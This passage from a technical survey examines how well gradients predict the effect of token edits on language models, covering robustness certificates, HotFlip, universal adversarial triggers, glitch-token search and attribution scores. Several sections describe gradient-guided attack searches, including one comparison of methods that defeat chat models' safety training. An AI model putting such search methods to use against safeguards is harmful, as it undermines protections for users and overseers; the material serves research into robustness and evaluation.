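The formula replaces ‖g‖ in the estimated distance m/‖g‖ with L, which bounds the slope throughout the ball. In the earlier example, the margin falls as 3 − 0.6s − 0.1s², the estimate was 5 and the true distance was about 3.2. The slope at distance s has size 0.6 + 0.2s, so a ball of radius r has L = 0.6 + 0.2r. The guaranteed distance is the smaller of r and m/L. Since m/L falls as r grows, the guarantee is largest when the two are equal, at about r = 2.65. No change smaller than this can bring the margin to zero, although the true distance is somewhat larger.

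### Self-attention has no global constant

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. Kim and colleagues proved that standard attention, which scores pairs of positions by a dot product, has no finite global constant. The case where each token's vector is a single number shows why. Attention at position i computes a score a·xᵢ·xⱼ for every position j, where a combines the query and key weights. The output at position i is the average of the inputs, weighted by the softmax of these scores.

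If xᵢ = 0, all N scores are zero, every position gets the weight 1/N, and the output is the plain average. The derivative of that output with respect to xᵢ is then

1/N + a × (variance of x₁, …, x_N).

The first term is the direct share of xᵢ in the average. The second term appears because moving xᵢ away from zero shifts attention from some inputs to others, and this shift changes the average more when those inputs are further apart. For the inputs 0, t and −t with a = 1, the derivative is 1 at t = 1, about 67 at t = 10 and about 6,700 at t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases.

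*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real prompts come from a finite set, so their embeddings are bounded, and attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set. Kim and colleagues agree, but warn that the constant depends on the range of the inputs. In the example, it grows with the square of the inputs' size. A finite constant can therefore be far too large to certify anything useful.

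### How the attention pattern affects the local bound

The softmax itself is much better behaved. Many papers assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 for it, and Nair proved that the right value is 1/2. If the softmax outputs are p₁, …, p_N, row i of its Jacobian has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in the row add up to

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

which is at most 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its columns obey the same limit, and a standard inequality extends the limit from row and column sums to the usual L2 norm and every other p-norm.

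Nair then tested how close real models come to the bound. He took the attention scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B computed for 100 prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, added small random disturbances and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. It was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. Both are maxima over a very large number of attention rows, so they show only that some rows come close to the bound. They also measure sensitivity to the attention scores, which is only one step between the embeddings and the answer.

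Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the softmax Jacobian to bound a whole attention head. If X holds the input vectors, P the attention weights, A the combined query and key weights and W the value weights, the head's Jacobian J satisfies

‖J‖ ≤ ‖W‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖),

where M(Pᵢ) is the softmax Jacobian for row i of P. The norm of M is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are now the two largest weights in the row. This expression peaks at 1/2 when two positions share all the attention equally. It is close to zero when one position takes nearly everything, or when the attention spreads thinly over many positions.

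The bound is lowest for a saturated head, where a gradient is also most misleading. With two positions whose scores differ by 8, the norm of M is about 0.0007. But the bound applies to the Jacobian at the current input. Yudin and colleagues correctly remark that continuity extends it to a neighbourhood, but continuity alone doesn't determine how large that neighbourhood is. If a token swap reverses the two scores, any continuous path from the old input to the new one passes through a tie, where the norm is 1/2, about 750 times higher. To certify the swap, we would need the bound's maximum over the whole path.

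Yudin and colleagues tested their bound on 5,000 images, but not on a language model. It was tighter than earlier bounds in every head and layer of ViT-L, an image transformer that processes 196 positions at a time. It may lose that advantage on long prompts, because it can grow in proportion to the number of positions N. Luo and colleagues compare it with a bound by Castin and colleagues that grows only with the square root of N.

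### Multiplying layer bounds

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network. If two layers can each stretch a difference by at most 10, together they can stretch it by at most 100. This bound is always valid but often very loose, because consecutive layers need not stretch the same direction most. Suppose the first layer multiplies two numbers by 10 and 0.1 respectively, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

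Nonlinear layers also loosen the bound, since one layer may be steepest at an input that the previous layer never produces near the text in question. Multiplying the constants across blocks compounds the error. A transformer adds each block's output to its input, so a block with constant c has a combined constant of up to 1 + c. A model with 32 layers has 64 such blocks. Even if c were only 0.5, the product would be 1.5⁶⁴, or about 190 billion, and a margin of 10 would guarantee a radius of roughly 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Computing the exact constant instead is NP-hard even for plain fully connected networks, as Kim and colleagues note.

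### Interval certificates for listed synonyms

A certificate for word substitutions avoids a single constant for the network. It starts from the set of allowed inputs and tracks what each layer could output for that set. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, do this with interval bound propagation:

1. List the allowed replacements for every word. They used up to eight neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart, and dropped those that a language model found implausible in context.
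2. For each entry of the embedding, record the smallest and largest value among the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains all of them.
3. Pass the box through the network. A linear layer takes whichever end of each range gives the lowest or highest result, and an increasing function maps the two ends directly. A product needs all four combinations of ends. For the largest possible softmax weight, the word's own score takes its upper end and all the others take their lower ends.
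4. Compare the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logit of each rival. If the correct class still wins, no allowed combination of replacements can change the answer.

Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0), "fine" (0.8, 0.4) and "great" (1.2, 0.2). The box containing them runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in the first entry and from 0 to 0.4 in the second. If the margin is twice the first entry minus the second, it lies between 1.2 and 2.4 across the box. It is always positive, so none of these substitutions changes the answer. The actual margins for the three words are 2, 1.2 and 2.2. The upper bound of 2.4 comes from the point (1.2, 0), which is in the box but is not the embedding of any of the three words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) tightens the bounds by evaluating the first layer at the substituted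 inputs themselves, which would give 1.2 to 2.2 here, and uses ordinary intervals for later layers.

A certificate helps most when there are too many cases to test. The film reviews in the IMDB dataset that Jia and colleagues used have a median of 10³¹ allowed versions each. Their best model, a small convolutional network, was provably right on every allowed version for 74.2 per cent of the test reviews. It stayed right on 75.0 per cent when they searched for damaging substitutions, so the proof missed very few reviews on which the model was robust. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a network that summed word vectors reached 72.7 per cent.

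These networks were trained to keep the intervals narrow, which lowered their accuracy on the original reviews from 89 to 81 per cent. Without such training, the same kind of convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 0.1 per cent, though it was still right on 7.9 per cent of reviews after the search. A failed certificate can therefore mean either that the answer changes or that the intervals are too wide to prove that it doesn't.

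The failures also show that the margin alone is a poor warning. In 92 per cent of the cases where a substitution changed the normally trained network's answer, the network had been more than 70 per cent confident on the original text. One review changed from negative to positive when "finally found a movie worse than" became "finally discovered a movie worse than". The network with narrow intervals had been that confident in only 14 per cent of its failures. This pattern fits the safe radius m/L, because a large margin protects an answer only if the output can't fall steeply.

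### Linear relaxation for transformers

Interval arithmetic doesn't track how quantities depend on one another. Suppose two units in a later layer both equal the first entry of the embedding, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4, as if the two units could vary separately. Each further layer can multiply such errors.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, keep more of this information. For each unit they compute two linear functions of the disturbed embeddings, one that is never above the unit's value and one that is never below it. In the example both units keep the same linear function, and the difference cancels to 0. Attention is harder because it multiplies two varying numbers, such as a query entry x and a key entry y. If x is at least l and y is at least k, then (x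 − l)(y − k) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

xy ≥ kx + ly − kl.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, as required. A similar step gives a ceiling, and straight lines above and below the exponential and the reciprocal take care of the softmax. At the end, the margin satisfies

margin ≥ Λ · x + Δ

for every embedding x within a distance ε of the original x₀, where Λ is a vector of slopes and Δ a constant. The worst case in the ball is Λ · x₀ + Δ − ε‖Λ‖, and if that is positive the answer can't change. Λ acts like a gradient here, but Δ makes the line stay below the margin throughout the ball, which a tangent generally doesn't. Both depend on ε, so a search for the largest safe radius has to recompute them each time.

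Shi and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with one to three layers and 256-entry internal vectors, after simplifying layer normalisation to tighten the bounds. They disturbed one position at a time in ten sentences from Yelp reviews. For the most fragile position in each sentence, the average distances were:

| Layers | Safe radius, intervals | Safe radius, linear relaxation | Distance to the nearest word that changes the answer |
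|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.384 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.116 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.042 | 0.826 |

The radius from linear relaxation shrinks to a ninth of its size as the model grows from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest damaging word increases slightly. Most of the shrinkage therefore probably comes from looseness in the proof. Some may be real, because a vector that matches no word could change the answer at a smaller distance than any word does.

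The safe radii also identified important words better than gradient norms did. Shi and colleagues tested both methods on a one-layer model, using 100 sentences in which people had rated the sentiment of single words. The words that the safe radii picked as least important had ratings an average of 0.01 from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.40 for the gradient norms, which sometimes picked strongly emotional words. For the words picked as most important, the averages were 0.57 with the radii and 0.47 with the gradient norms. The comparison somewhat favours the radii, because Shi and colleagues divided them by the length of each word's embedding and describe no such correction for the gradients.

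They left out BERT, a much larger pretrained model, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly. Two years later, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried plain intervals on BERT and got no usable result, because the intervals widened exponentially with depth. Its own framework certified 76.45 per cent of IMDB reviews and 90.58 per cent of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) identified only two earlier lines of work on verifying transformers, both on sentiment classification. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) reports that exact output ranges remain difficult to compute, and it still builds on linear relaxation. None of these results certifies the written answers of a model with billions of parameters.

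### Insertions, paraphrases and long answers

A ball around a word's embedding may not contain the embedding of any other word. For the three-layer model, the certified radius is only a twentieth of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer, so the ball may exclude even harmless synonyms. Certificates for listed synonyms cover real edits, including every combination of the listed substitutions, but they don't cover words outside the list.

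Neither kind of bound covers an inserted word, because the extra token puts the edited text outside both the ball and the box. Deletions cause the same problem, and most paraphrases involve an insertion or a deletion. Jia and colleagues name insertions and deletions as future work, and leave open whether intervals can give useful bounds for tasks such as translation, where the output is text.

If a model always writes its top-scoring token, we could in principle certify its answer one token at a time. We first prove that the first token stays the same for all allowed prompts, then hold it fixed and examine the second. A 500-token answer needs 500 such proofs, and a near-tie between two synonyms anywhere in the answer would make certification fail, even if both continuations were correct.

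### Bounds for chains of reasoning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, replace token-by-token writing with a simpler model. Chain of thought means that a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wang and colleagues represent the whole question by one vector x and the reasoning after step k by another vector, h(k) = f(h(k−1), x). They then assume that one step can't amplify differences by more than fixed factors:

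‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖, with γ < 1.

A disturbance δ of the question enters again at every step with a factor of at most C, while its effect on earlier reasoning shrinks by γ each time. Adding up these contributions gives their bound on the change after K steps:

(Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest change after the first step per unit of disturbance. As K grows, the bound approaches C‖δ‖/(1 − γ). Wang and colleagues draw two conclusions: that longer reasoning dampens a disturbance, and that no amount of reasoning removes it.

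Neither conclusion follows from the bound. The bound falls with K only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). But every chain starts from the same blank state, so the assumption limits A to at most C, and the bound rises with every step. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 2, the bound is 3‖δ‖ after one step, 3.5‖δ‖ after two and 4‖δ‖ in the limit. The second conclusion fails because the bound is only an upper limit on the change, so a model unaffected by the disturbance would also satisfy it.

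The assumption is also doubtful for written reasoning. When two next tokens are tied, an arbitrarily small disturbance can determine which one the model writes. The embedding of the chosen token then jumps by a fixed distance, so no finite C can hold for continuous inputs. Wang and colleagues' more detailed result, that larger input and internal vectors reduce the tolerable disturbance, is for a one-layer attention model without a softmax.

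Their experiments are still informative. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, using many differently worded prompts, and measured how much the final answers varied. Variation generally fell as the reasoning got longer, then levelled off. It rose with the distance between the prompts' embeddings (correlation 0.62). These trends combine results from different models and questions, and the models that wrote long reasoning were also more capable, so the longer reasoning may not be why the answers varied less.

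## Tests that edit the text where the gradient points

No certificate yet covers the written answers of large language models, so most of the evidence about real edits comes from making the edits and running the model. If the first-order estimates for token swaps are good, the swaps they rank highest should do the most damage.

Researchers have often edited text where the gradient points, but mostly to make models fail and seldom to test how well the gradient predicts an edit's effect. Many of their searches use the gradient only to shortlist edits, then run the model on every shortlisted edit and keep the most damaging one. Such a search can succeed even when the gradient's estimates are poor, because trying many edits turns up some damaging ones.

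### How HotFlip chooses an edit

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads text one character at a time. HotFlip estimates the rise in loss from each "flip", the replacement of one character by another, with the same formula as for a token swap. The search goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier forward on the text, then backward from the loss on the correct label. This gives a derivative for every character of the alphabet at every position.
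2. Score every possible flip by its estimated rise in loss. An insertion counts as a series of flips, because the later characters of the word all move one place to the right, and a deletion moves them to the left. Longer series would score higher simply by having more terms, so divide the estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of flips.
3. Keep the edited texts with the highest scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept ten.
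4. Run the classifier forward and backward on each of these, estimate the next edit from the new gradients and add its estimate to the text's score.
5. Stop when the classifier gives a wrong answer with the required confidence, or when the budget of edits runs out.

For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 and a budget of 20 edits, HotFlip takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Computing the exact loss of every flip at every step would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

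Step 4 makes this an easier test than predicting the combined effect of 20 edits from the gradient at the original text would be. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each edit, so later estimates account for the edits already made. But it scores edits using only these estimates, never the real loss, which makes it a purer test of the gradient than most later methods.

### Misspelled characters and swapped words

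The main test used AG's News, a collection of news stories on four topics. The attack could change up to 10 per cent of a story's characters, and each edit had to turn a word into a non-word to avoid changing the meaning. HotFlip made the classifier choose the wrong topic with a confidence of at least 0.9 for more than 90 per cent of the stories. When the required confidence was 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18 per cent of the characters. In one story about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from World, with 57 per cent confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95 per cent. The edits affected people much less, lowering their median accuracy from 87.49 to 85.71 per cent.

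Random character changes did much less damage than HotFlip's. The comparison is a little uneven, because the random attack was greedy while HotFlip kept ten candidate texts at a time, and a greedy version of HotFlip was also weaker than this one, especially at high confidence. Still, the gradient clearly carried useful information about these edits.

That is surprising, because changing one character can be a large step inside the model. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words whose internal vectors were most similar to the new word's were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals". So the gradient helped to find damaging edits even where the network's response was probably far from linear. The attack's success doesn't establish how accurate the estimated rises in loss were, and the paper doesn't compare them with the actual rises.

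The method succeeded far less often with words. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied it to a small network that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative, with constraints meant to preserve the meaning. A word and its replacement had to be the same part of speech, and their embeddings had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. The method also did not replace common function words or swap a word for another form of itself. With one or two swaps per sentence, it produced only 41 successful examples, 2 per cent of the sentences that the network had classified correctly. In one of them, replacing "good" with "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable" made the network classify a plainly negative sentence as positive.

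The 2 per cent could mean that few damaging synonyms exist, or that they exist and the gradient missed them. So few replacements meet these constraints that running the network on all of them would have been feasible and would have shown which is true, but the paper reports no such check. The number of edits probably matters too. When Jia and colleagues used a search to replace words throughout long film reviews, an ordinarily trained network failed on most of the reviews.

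### Triggers that work on many texts

Two years after HotFlip, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to find short phrases that cause a chosen error when added to almost any input. A single added word could make a sentiment classifier label negative texts as positive, according to the summary in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026). The method also worked on question answering, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and text generation with GPT-2.

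Such a trigger has to work on texts the search did not use. Gradients computed on some texts can therefore lead to edits that damage others, which would be unlikely if each gradient reflected only the quirks of one input. But the search keeps updating the trigger until it finds a good one, so a successful trigger is weak evidence that any single gradient estimate was accurate.

The method also updates each token of a trigger separately, and the resulting phrases are usually nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) points out that such phrases are easy to detect by checking whether the text makes sense, and presents a way to generate more natural ones.

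### Gradient-guided swaps in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

*How Perturbations Propagate*, by Chan, Liu and colleagues, compares gradient-guided swaps with random ones on newer models. They used 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and chose positions in them at random. At each position, they shortlisted the 50 tokens with the largest estimated rise in loss, ran the model with each, and kept the one with the highest actual loss if it raised the loss. As a control, they put one random token from the vocabulary at each position the attack had changed.

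The loss here is the average negative log-probability per token, so when it rises by 1, the probability of a typical token falls by a factor of about 2.7. GPT-2's loss on the clean passages was 3.92.

| Model | 5% of tokens, gradient-guided | 5%, random | 30%, gradient-guided | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
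| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The gradient-guided swaps did more damage than random swaps in all six models at both rates. At 30 per cent, the gap was 2.5 in GPT-2 and about 1.2 in the two Qwen models. Guiding the swaps had a much smaller effect on what the models wrote next. GPT-2 scored 0.57 after random swaps and 0.64 after gradient-guided ones, on a scale from 0 (the same continuation as for the clean passage) to 1 (a completely different one).

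Chan and colleagues correctly conclude that the choice of replacement matters, as well as the number and position of the edits. But that choice used both the gradient's shortlist and 50 measurements of the real loss, while the random control used neither, only a single draw at each position. The gap between 11.03 and 8.52 therefore doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution.

Another experiment in the paper's appendix gives a rough estimate of that share. GPT-2's loss was 8.91 with a shortlist of one, which limited the attack to the gradient's top candidate, and 11.65 with a shortlist of 100. Random tokens produced a loss of 8.52, so the top candidate added about 0.4, and choosing among 100 candidates by real loss added another 2.7. The gradient's first choice therefore accounted for only about an eighth of the extra damage. The split is approximate because the random swaps matched the positions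 from a different run, with a shortlist of 50.

The order within the shortlist also seems to matter little. If the gradient ranked the most damaging tokens first, the first few candidates should produce most of the increase in loss. Between one and five candidates, the loss rose by 0.22 per extra candidate, to about 9.8, only a third of the way to 11.65. Random draws from a bell curve would do better, since the expected best of five is 46 per cent of the way from an average draw to the expected best of 100. The comparison is loose because real losses need not follow a bell curve and later edits build on earlier ones.

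The design of the test may partly explain why the gradient did poorly. By the paper's formula, the loss measures how well the model predicts the edited text, including the new tokens. A foreign token therefore raises the loss both by disturbing the predictions after it and by being hard to predict from the words before it. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding reflects only the first effect, because a token's own embedding isn't part of the input when the model predicts that token. Choosing by real loss counts both effects, so some of the rise from 8.91 to 11.65 may come from the difficulty of predicting the new tokens, which no input gradient could have captured.

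### Random candidates with the same selection

The missing control would be to draw 50 random tokens at each position, run the model with each one, and keep the most damaging. It would take as many forward passes as the gradient-guided attack and no backward passes.

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, ran a similar test on a harmless task. They started from a generated image and searched for a text prompt that matches it, using CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. One method drew candidates from the token swaps with the best gradient estimates, and the other drew swaps at random. Both ran for 3,000 steps, measuring the actual match for 512 candidates at each step and keeping the best.

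The two methods performed almost alike. Each came close to its best prompt within about 25 steps and then improved slowly. The gradient-guided search did somewhat better at matching the image, which both methods were maximising. But Williams and colleagues found little difference between the methods when they generated new images from the recovered prompts or compared the prompts' wording with the originals. They ask in their discussion why gradient information matters so little.

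The number of candidates probably explains part of this result. With 512 real measurements per step, even random proposals are likely to include a good swap, so a better shortlist adds little. The gradient should help more when each measurement takes so much compute that the search can make only a few.

Another method in the same comparison, PEZ, fits this view. It moves the prompt's embeddings along the gradient and then to the nearest real tokens, using one forward and one backward pass per step and no shortlist. Its prompts matched the image nearly as well as those from the gradient-guided search, and they produced images closer to the originals. The gradient must be informative for that to work. But PEZ also benefits from selection, because it returns the best prompt from 3,000 steps, and its typical prompt was much worse than its best.

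Gradient-guided search can also defeat the safety training of chat models. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods, mainly on this task, with equal compute on four models of 8 to 26 billion parameters. The best method, which uses gradients, had an average rank of about 3. A version of it with random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5, roughly level with the most common gradient-guided method. The gap of about 2 ranks exceeds the 1.48 needed for statistical significance, so the gradient probably helped. However, the version with the gradient also tried 128 candidates per step, compared with 32 for the random one.

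HotFlip came last in that comparison, significantly behind every other method. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a version that makes the swap ranked highest by the gradient at each step, without measuring its real effect. Measuring real effects without a gradient worked much better than this version, and using both worked best.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) compares word-substitution attacks with a strong random control. The control edits positions in random order and tries replacements until the classifier's answer changes, keeping any that bring the classifier closer to an error. The paper concludes that simple heuristics suffice for such attacks. A gradient-guided attack should beat this kind of control, not just a single random draw, before its success counts as evidence that the gradient helps.

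These comparisons all concern which token to insert, but a gradient may be more helpful for choosing where to edit, which Chan and colleagues did at random. *JoPA* (2024) searches for the group of prompt tokens whose masking makes the model's original answer least likely. It uses the gradient to choose the starting group and then to decide which tokens to exchange. Choosing the starting group uniformly at random instead gave the search a worse starting point. Choosing the exchanges that way left the original answer more likely at the end. This task adds no new tokens to the text, so the gradient has to rank only the prompt's own tokens, not the whole vocabulary.

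### Estimated gains against real ones

A more direct test is to make swaps at different gradient ranks and measure their effects. Cardoso and colleagues did this while looking for texts that activate particular features in Gemma 2 2B. These features are directions in the model's internal vectors that other researchers had found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each internal vector with a few active directions out of thousands. The gradient is taken of the feature's activation strength, and a good swap raises that strength.

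For 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier searches, sampled 64 swaps at a time from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates, and ran the model to see which swaps improved the feature's activation. The improvements were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 ranks, but the largest ones were concentrated at the top. The gradient ranking is therefore useful for a search that tries many candidates and keeps one, since the search needs only an occasional excellent swap, but it is much less useful for predicting the effect of a particular swap.

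The even spread was among tokens that all had good estimates. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the 1,024 best-ranked ones are the top 0.4 per cent. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary instead, more of the improvements had good gradient ranks. The estimate can apparently separate a promising part of the vocabulary from the rest, but it can barely order the tokens within that part.

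They also sampled replacements from the model's own next-token predictions. Among these, the tokens that helped were common at both the top and the bottom of the gradient ranking. The helpful tokens at the bottom, which the gradient had ranked as the worst choices, were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. This error is systematic, and a longer shortlist won't fix it because these tokens would be the last to enter.

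The experiment covers ranks, not the size of the estimates, so it can't show how far an estimated gain is from the real one. In the LSTM examples from *Make Text Unlearnable*, the estimates had the right sign but were far too small, which suggests that the error can be large.

### Searches that allow for the error

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address these weaknesses. It first builds prompts without gradients, by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then alternates at random between gradient-ranked swaps and swaps sampled from the model's predictions, so it can still reach useful tokens with low gradient rankings. It also keeps several separate groups of prompts, because a greedy search easily gets stuck. When the plain gradient-guided search was repeated from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20 per cent of the strongest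 activation in a reference collection of texts.

ADAPT found a stronger activation than the plain gradient-guided search for 70.4 per cent of 486 features. The plain search beat a method without gradients for only 56.4 per cent. It did better in the early layers, but the gradient-free method was slightly ahead in the last ones. We would expect this pattern if curvature builds up with depth, since only a few layers of computation separate the embeddings from a feature in layer 3. But the gradient-free method also produces more natural text, which may suit late-layer features better, so curvature may not be the cause.

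In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) limit the error by keeping the steps short. They look for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically, often because they were rare in its training data. A standard test is to ask the model to repeat the token. They differentiate the entropy of the model's prediction at the point where it should repeat the token. This entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. They use the first-order formula to estimate the entropy for only the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current token's. They then run the model on the eight with the highest estimates and continue from the one with the highest actual entropy.

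Across ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens it selected. The best earlier method, which looks for unusual embeddings and uses no gradient, found an average of 554. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier method found 664 and GlitchMiner found 568.

GlitchMiner generally found fewer glitch tokens when Wu and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood, and far fewer when they removed the limit. They attribute this to the linear estimate becoming less accurate with distance. That is plausible, but the cause could also be that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, which the paper notes when describing earlier work. A search that stays close to the last glitch token would then keep finding more of them even if its gradient were useless. Choosing at random among the 32 nearest tokens would have distinguished between these explanations. GlitchMiner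 also worked well when it ran the model on only the token with the highest estimated entropy, which shows that choosing by actual entropy isn't essential here, but clustering could produce that result too.

The starting text can matter more than the search itself. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used gradient-guided swaps to find unreadable prompts that make a model respond as it would to a natural prompt. They generated 100 responses to each natural prompt with Vicuna-7B, then searched for another prompt that made those responses as likely as possible. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess the original prompt from the responses. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, it found a prompt that matched the original's responses better than GPT-4's guess did in only 54 per cent of cases. When it started from GPT-4's guess, which was already close,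 it improved on that guess in 92 per cent.

For the original prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The distribution of responses to this guess had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 19.4 from the distribution for the original. For a garbled string that still contained "aerate soil" and "ways", the divergence was only 3.7. A reader would find GPT-4's fluent question much closer to the original, though it drops the request for two ways.

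Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the results readable by penalising unnatural wording, but the version without the penalty matched the original better for 70 per cent of prompts. Cardoso and colleagues likewise found that heavier penalties on unnatural text led to weaker activations. Much of the success of gradient-guided search therefore depends on strings that no person would write, so its success rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary rewording would change the answer.

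## Tests of gradient scores against removing or planting tokens

An attribution score estimates how much a prediction depends on a given token. Researchers test these scores in two main ways. In a removal test, they remove the highest-scoring tokens from a prompt and measure how much the output changes. This is a simpler test of a gradient than swapping tokens, because there are no replacements to choose. In a planted-truth test, they train a model to rely on a token they have chosen, then check whether that token gets the highest score.

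### How each score is calculated

In the table below, xₜ is the embedding of token t, and gₜ(x) is the gradient of the chosen output F with respect to xₜ when the whole input is x. Jₜ is the Jacobian of the model's final vector y with respect to xₜ. The three Scopes come from Liu and colleagues. The method in the last row comes from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026).

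| Method | Score for token t | Flaw it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖gₜ(x)‖ | (the starting point) |
| Gradient times input | gₜ(x) · xₜ | The norm ignores which token is actually there |
| Integrated gradients | (xₜ − x′ₜ) · ∫₀¹ gₜ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα | The gradient vanishes where the output is flat |
| Discretised integrated gradients | Σ (next point − current point) · gₜ(current point) | The straight path passes through points far from any word |
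| SmoothGrad | Average of gₜ(x + noise) over many noisy copies | The gradient varies erratically between nearby inputs |
| Semantic Scope | ‖wᵀJₜ‖ | (the gradient norm of one token's logit) |
| Fisher Scope | ‖u₁ᵀJₜ‖ | One logit leaves out other plausible answers |
| Temperature Scope | ‖ŷᵀJₜ‖ | One logit leaves out the model's overall confidence |
| HETA | Mₜ(βSₜ + γKₜ) | The gradient misses effects that appear only with larger changes |

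Gradient times input estimates the effect of removing a token. If removal means replacing the embedding xₜ with zeros, the embedding changes by −xₜ, and the first-order estimate of the change in F is −gₜ · xₜ. A score of 2 therefore means an estimated fall of 2 in F. The gradient norm can't give this estimate because it measures the slope in the steepest direction, which may be very different from the direction from the token to zero.

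Some papers use the same name for a different formula. Liu and colleagues multiply the matching entries of gₜ and xₜ, then take the L2 norm of the products instead of adding them. For xₜ = (1, 1) and gₜ = (3, −3), the sum is 0 but the norm is about 4.2. Going by the sum, removing the token should have no effect, but the norm could rank it among the most important tokens in the prompt.

### Integrated gradients on a saturated function

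Suppose a and b measure how strongly two words in a film review express praise, and the output is F = min(a + b, 1), which stops rising once a + b reaches 1. At a = b = 1, the sum is 2, so a tiny change in a or b leaves the output at 1. The gradient norm and gradient times input are therefore zero for both words, even though the output would be 0 if a and b were both 0.

Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real input x, then multiplying by x − x′. The baseline is meant to represent missing information and is often a vector of zeros. In the example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) goes through the points (α, α), where the sum is 2α. The slope for each word is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. The average slope is ½, so each word gets a score of ½.

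The scores add up to 1, which is exactly the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it holds in general:

Σ scoreₜ = F(x) − F(x′).

It follows from the chain rule. The derivative of F along the path is the sum, over all tokens, of the gradient times the token's direction of travel, and integrating that derivative gives the total change in F. Gradient times input scores don't generally add up to that change when F is nonlinear, and in this example they add up to 0.

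The scores depend on the baseline. If we start from (1, 0), where the first word is already at full strength, the output is 1 along the whole path and both words get a score of zero. Completeness still holds, because the scores sum to zero and the output doesn't change.

Completeness also doesn't guarantee that each score predicts the effect of removing its word. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, as the gradient predicts, but integrated gradients gives each word a score of ½. Removing both lowers the output by 1, which equals the sum of the two integrated gradients scores, while the gradient still predicts no change. Which method a test favours can therefore depend on how many tokens it removes.

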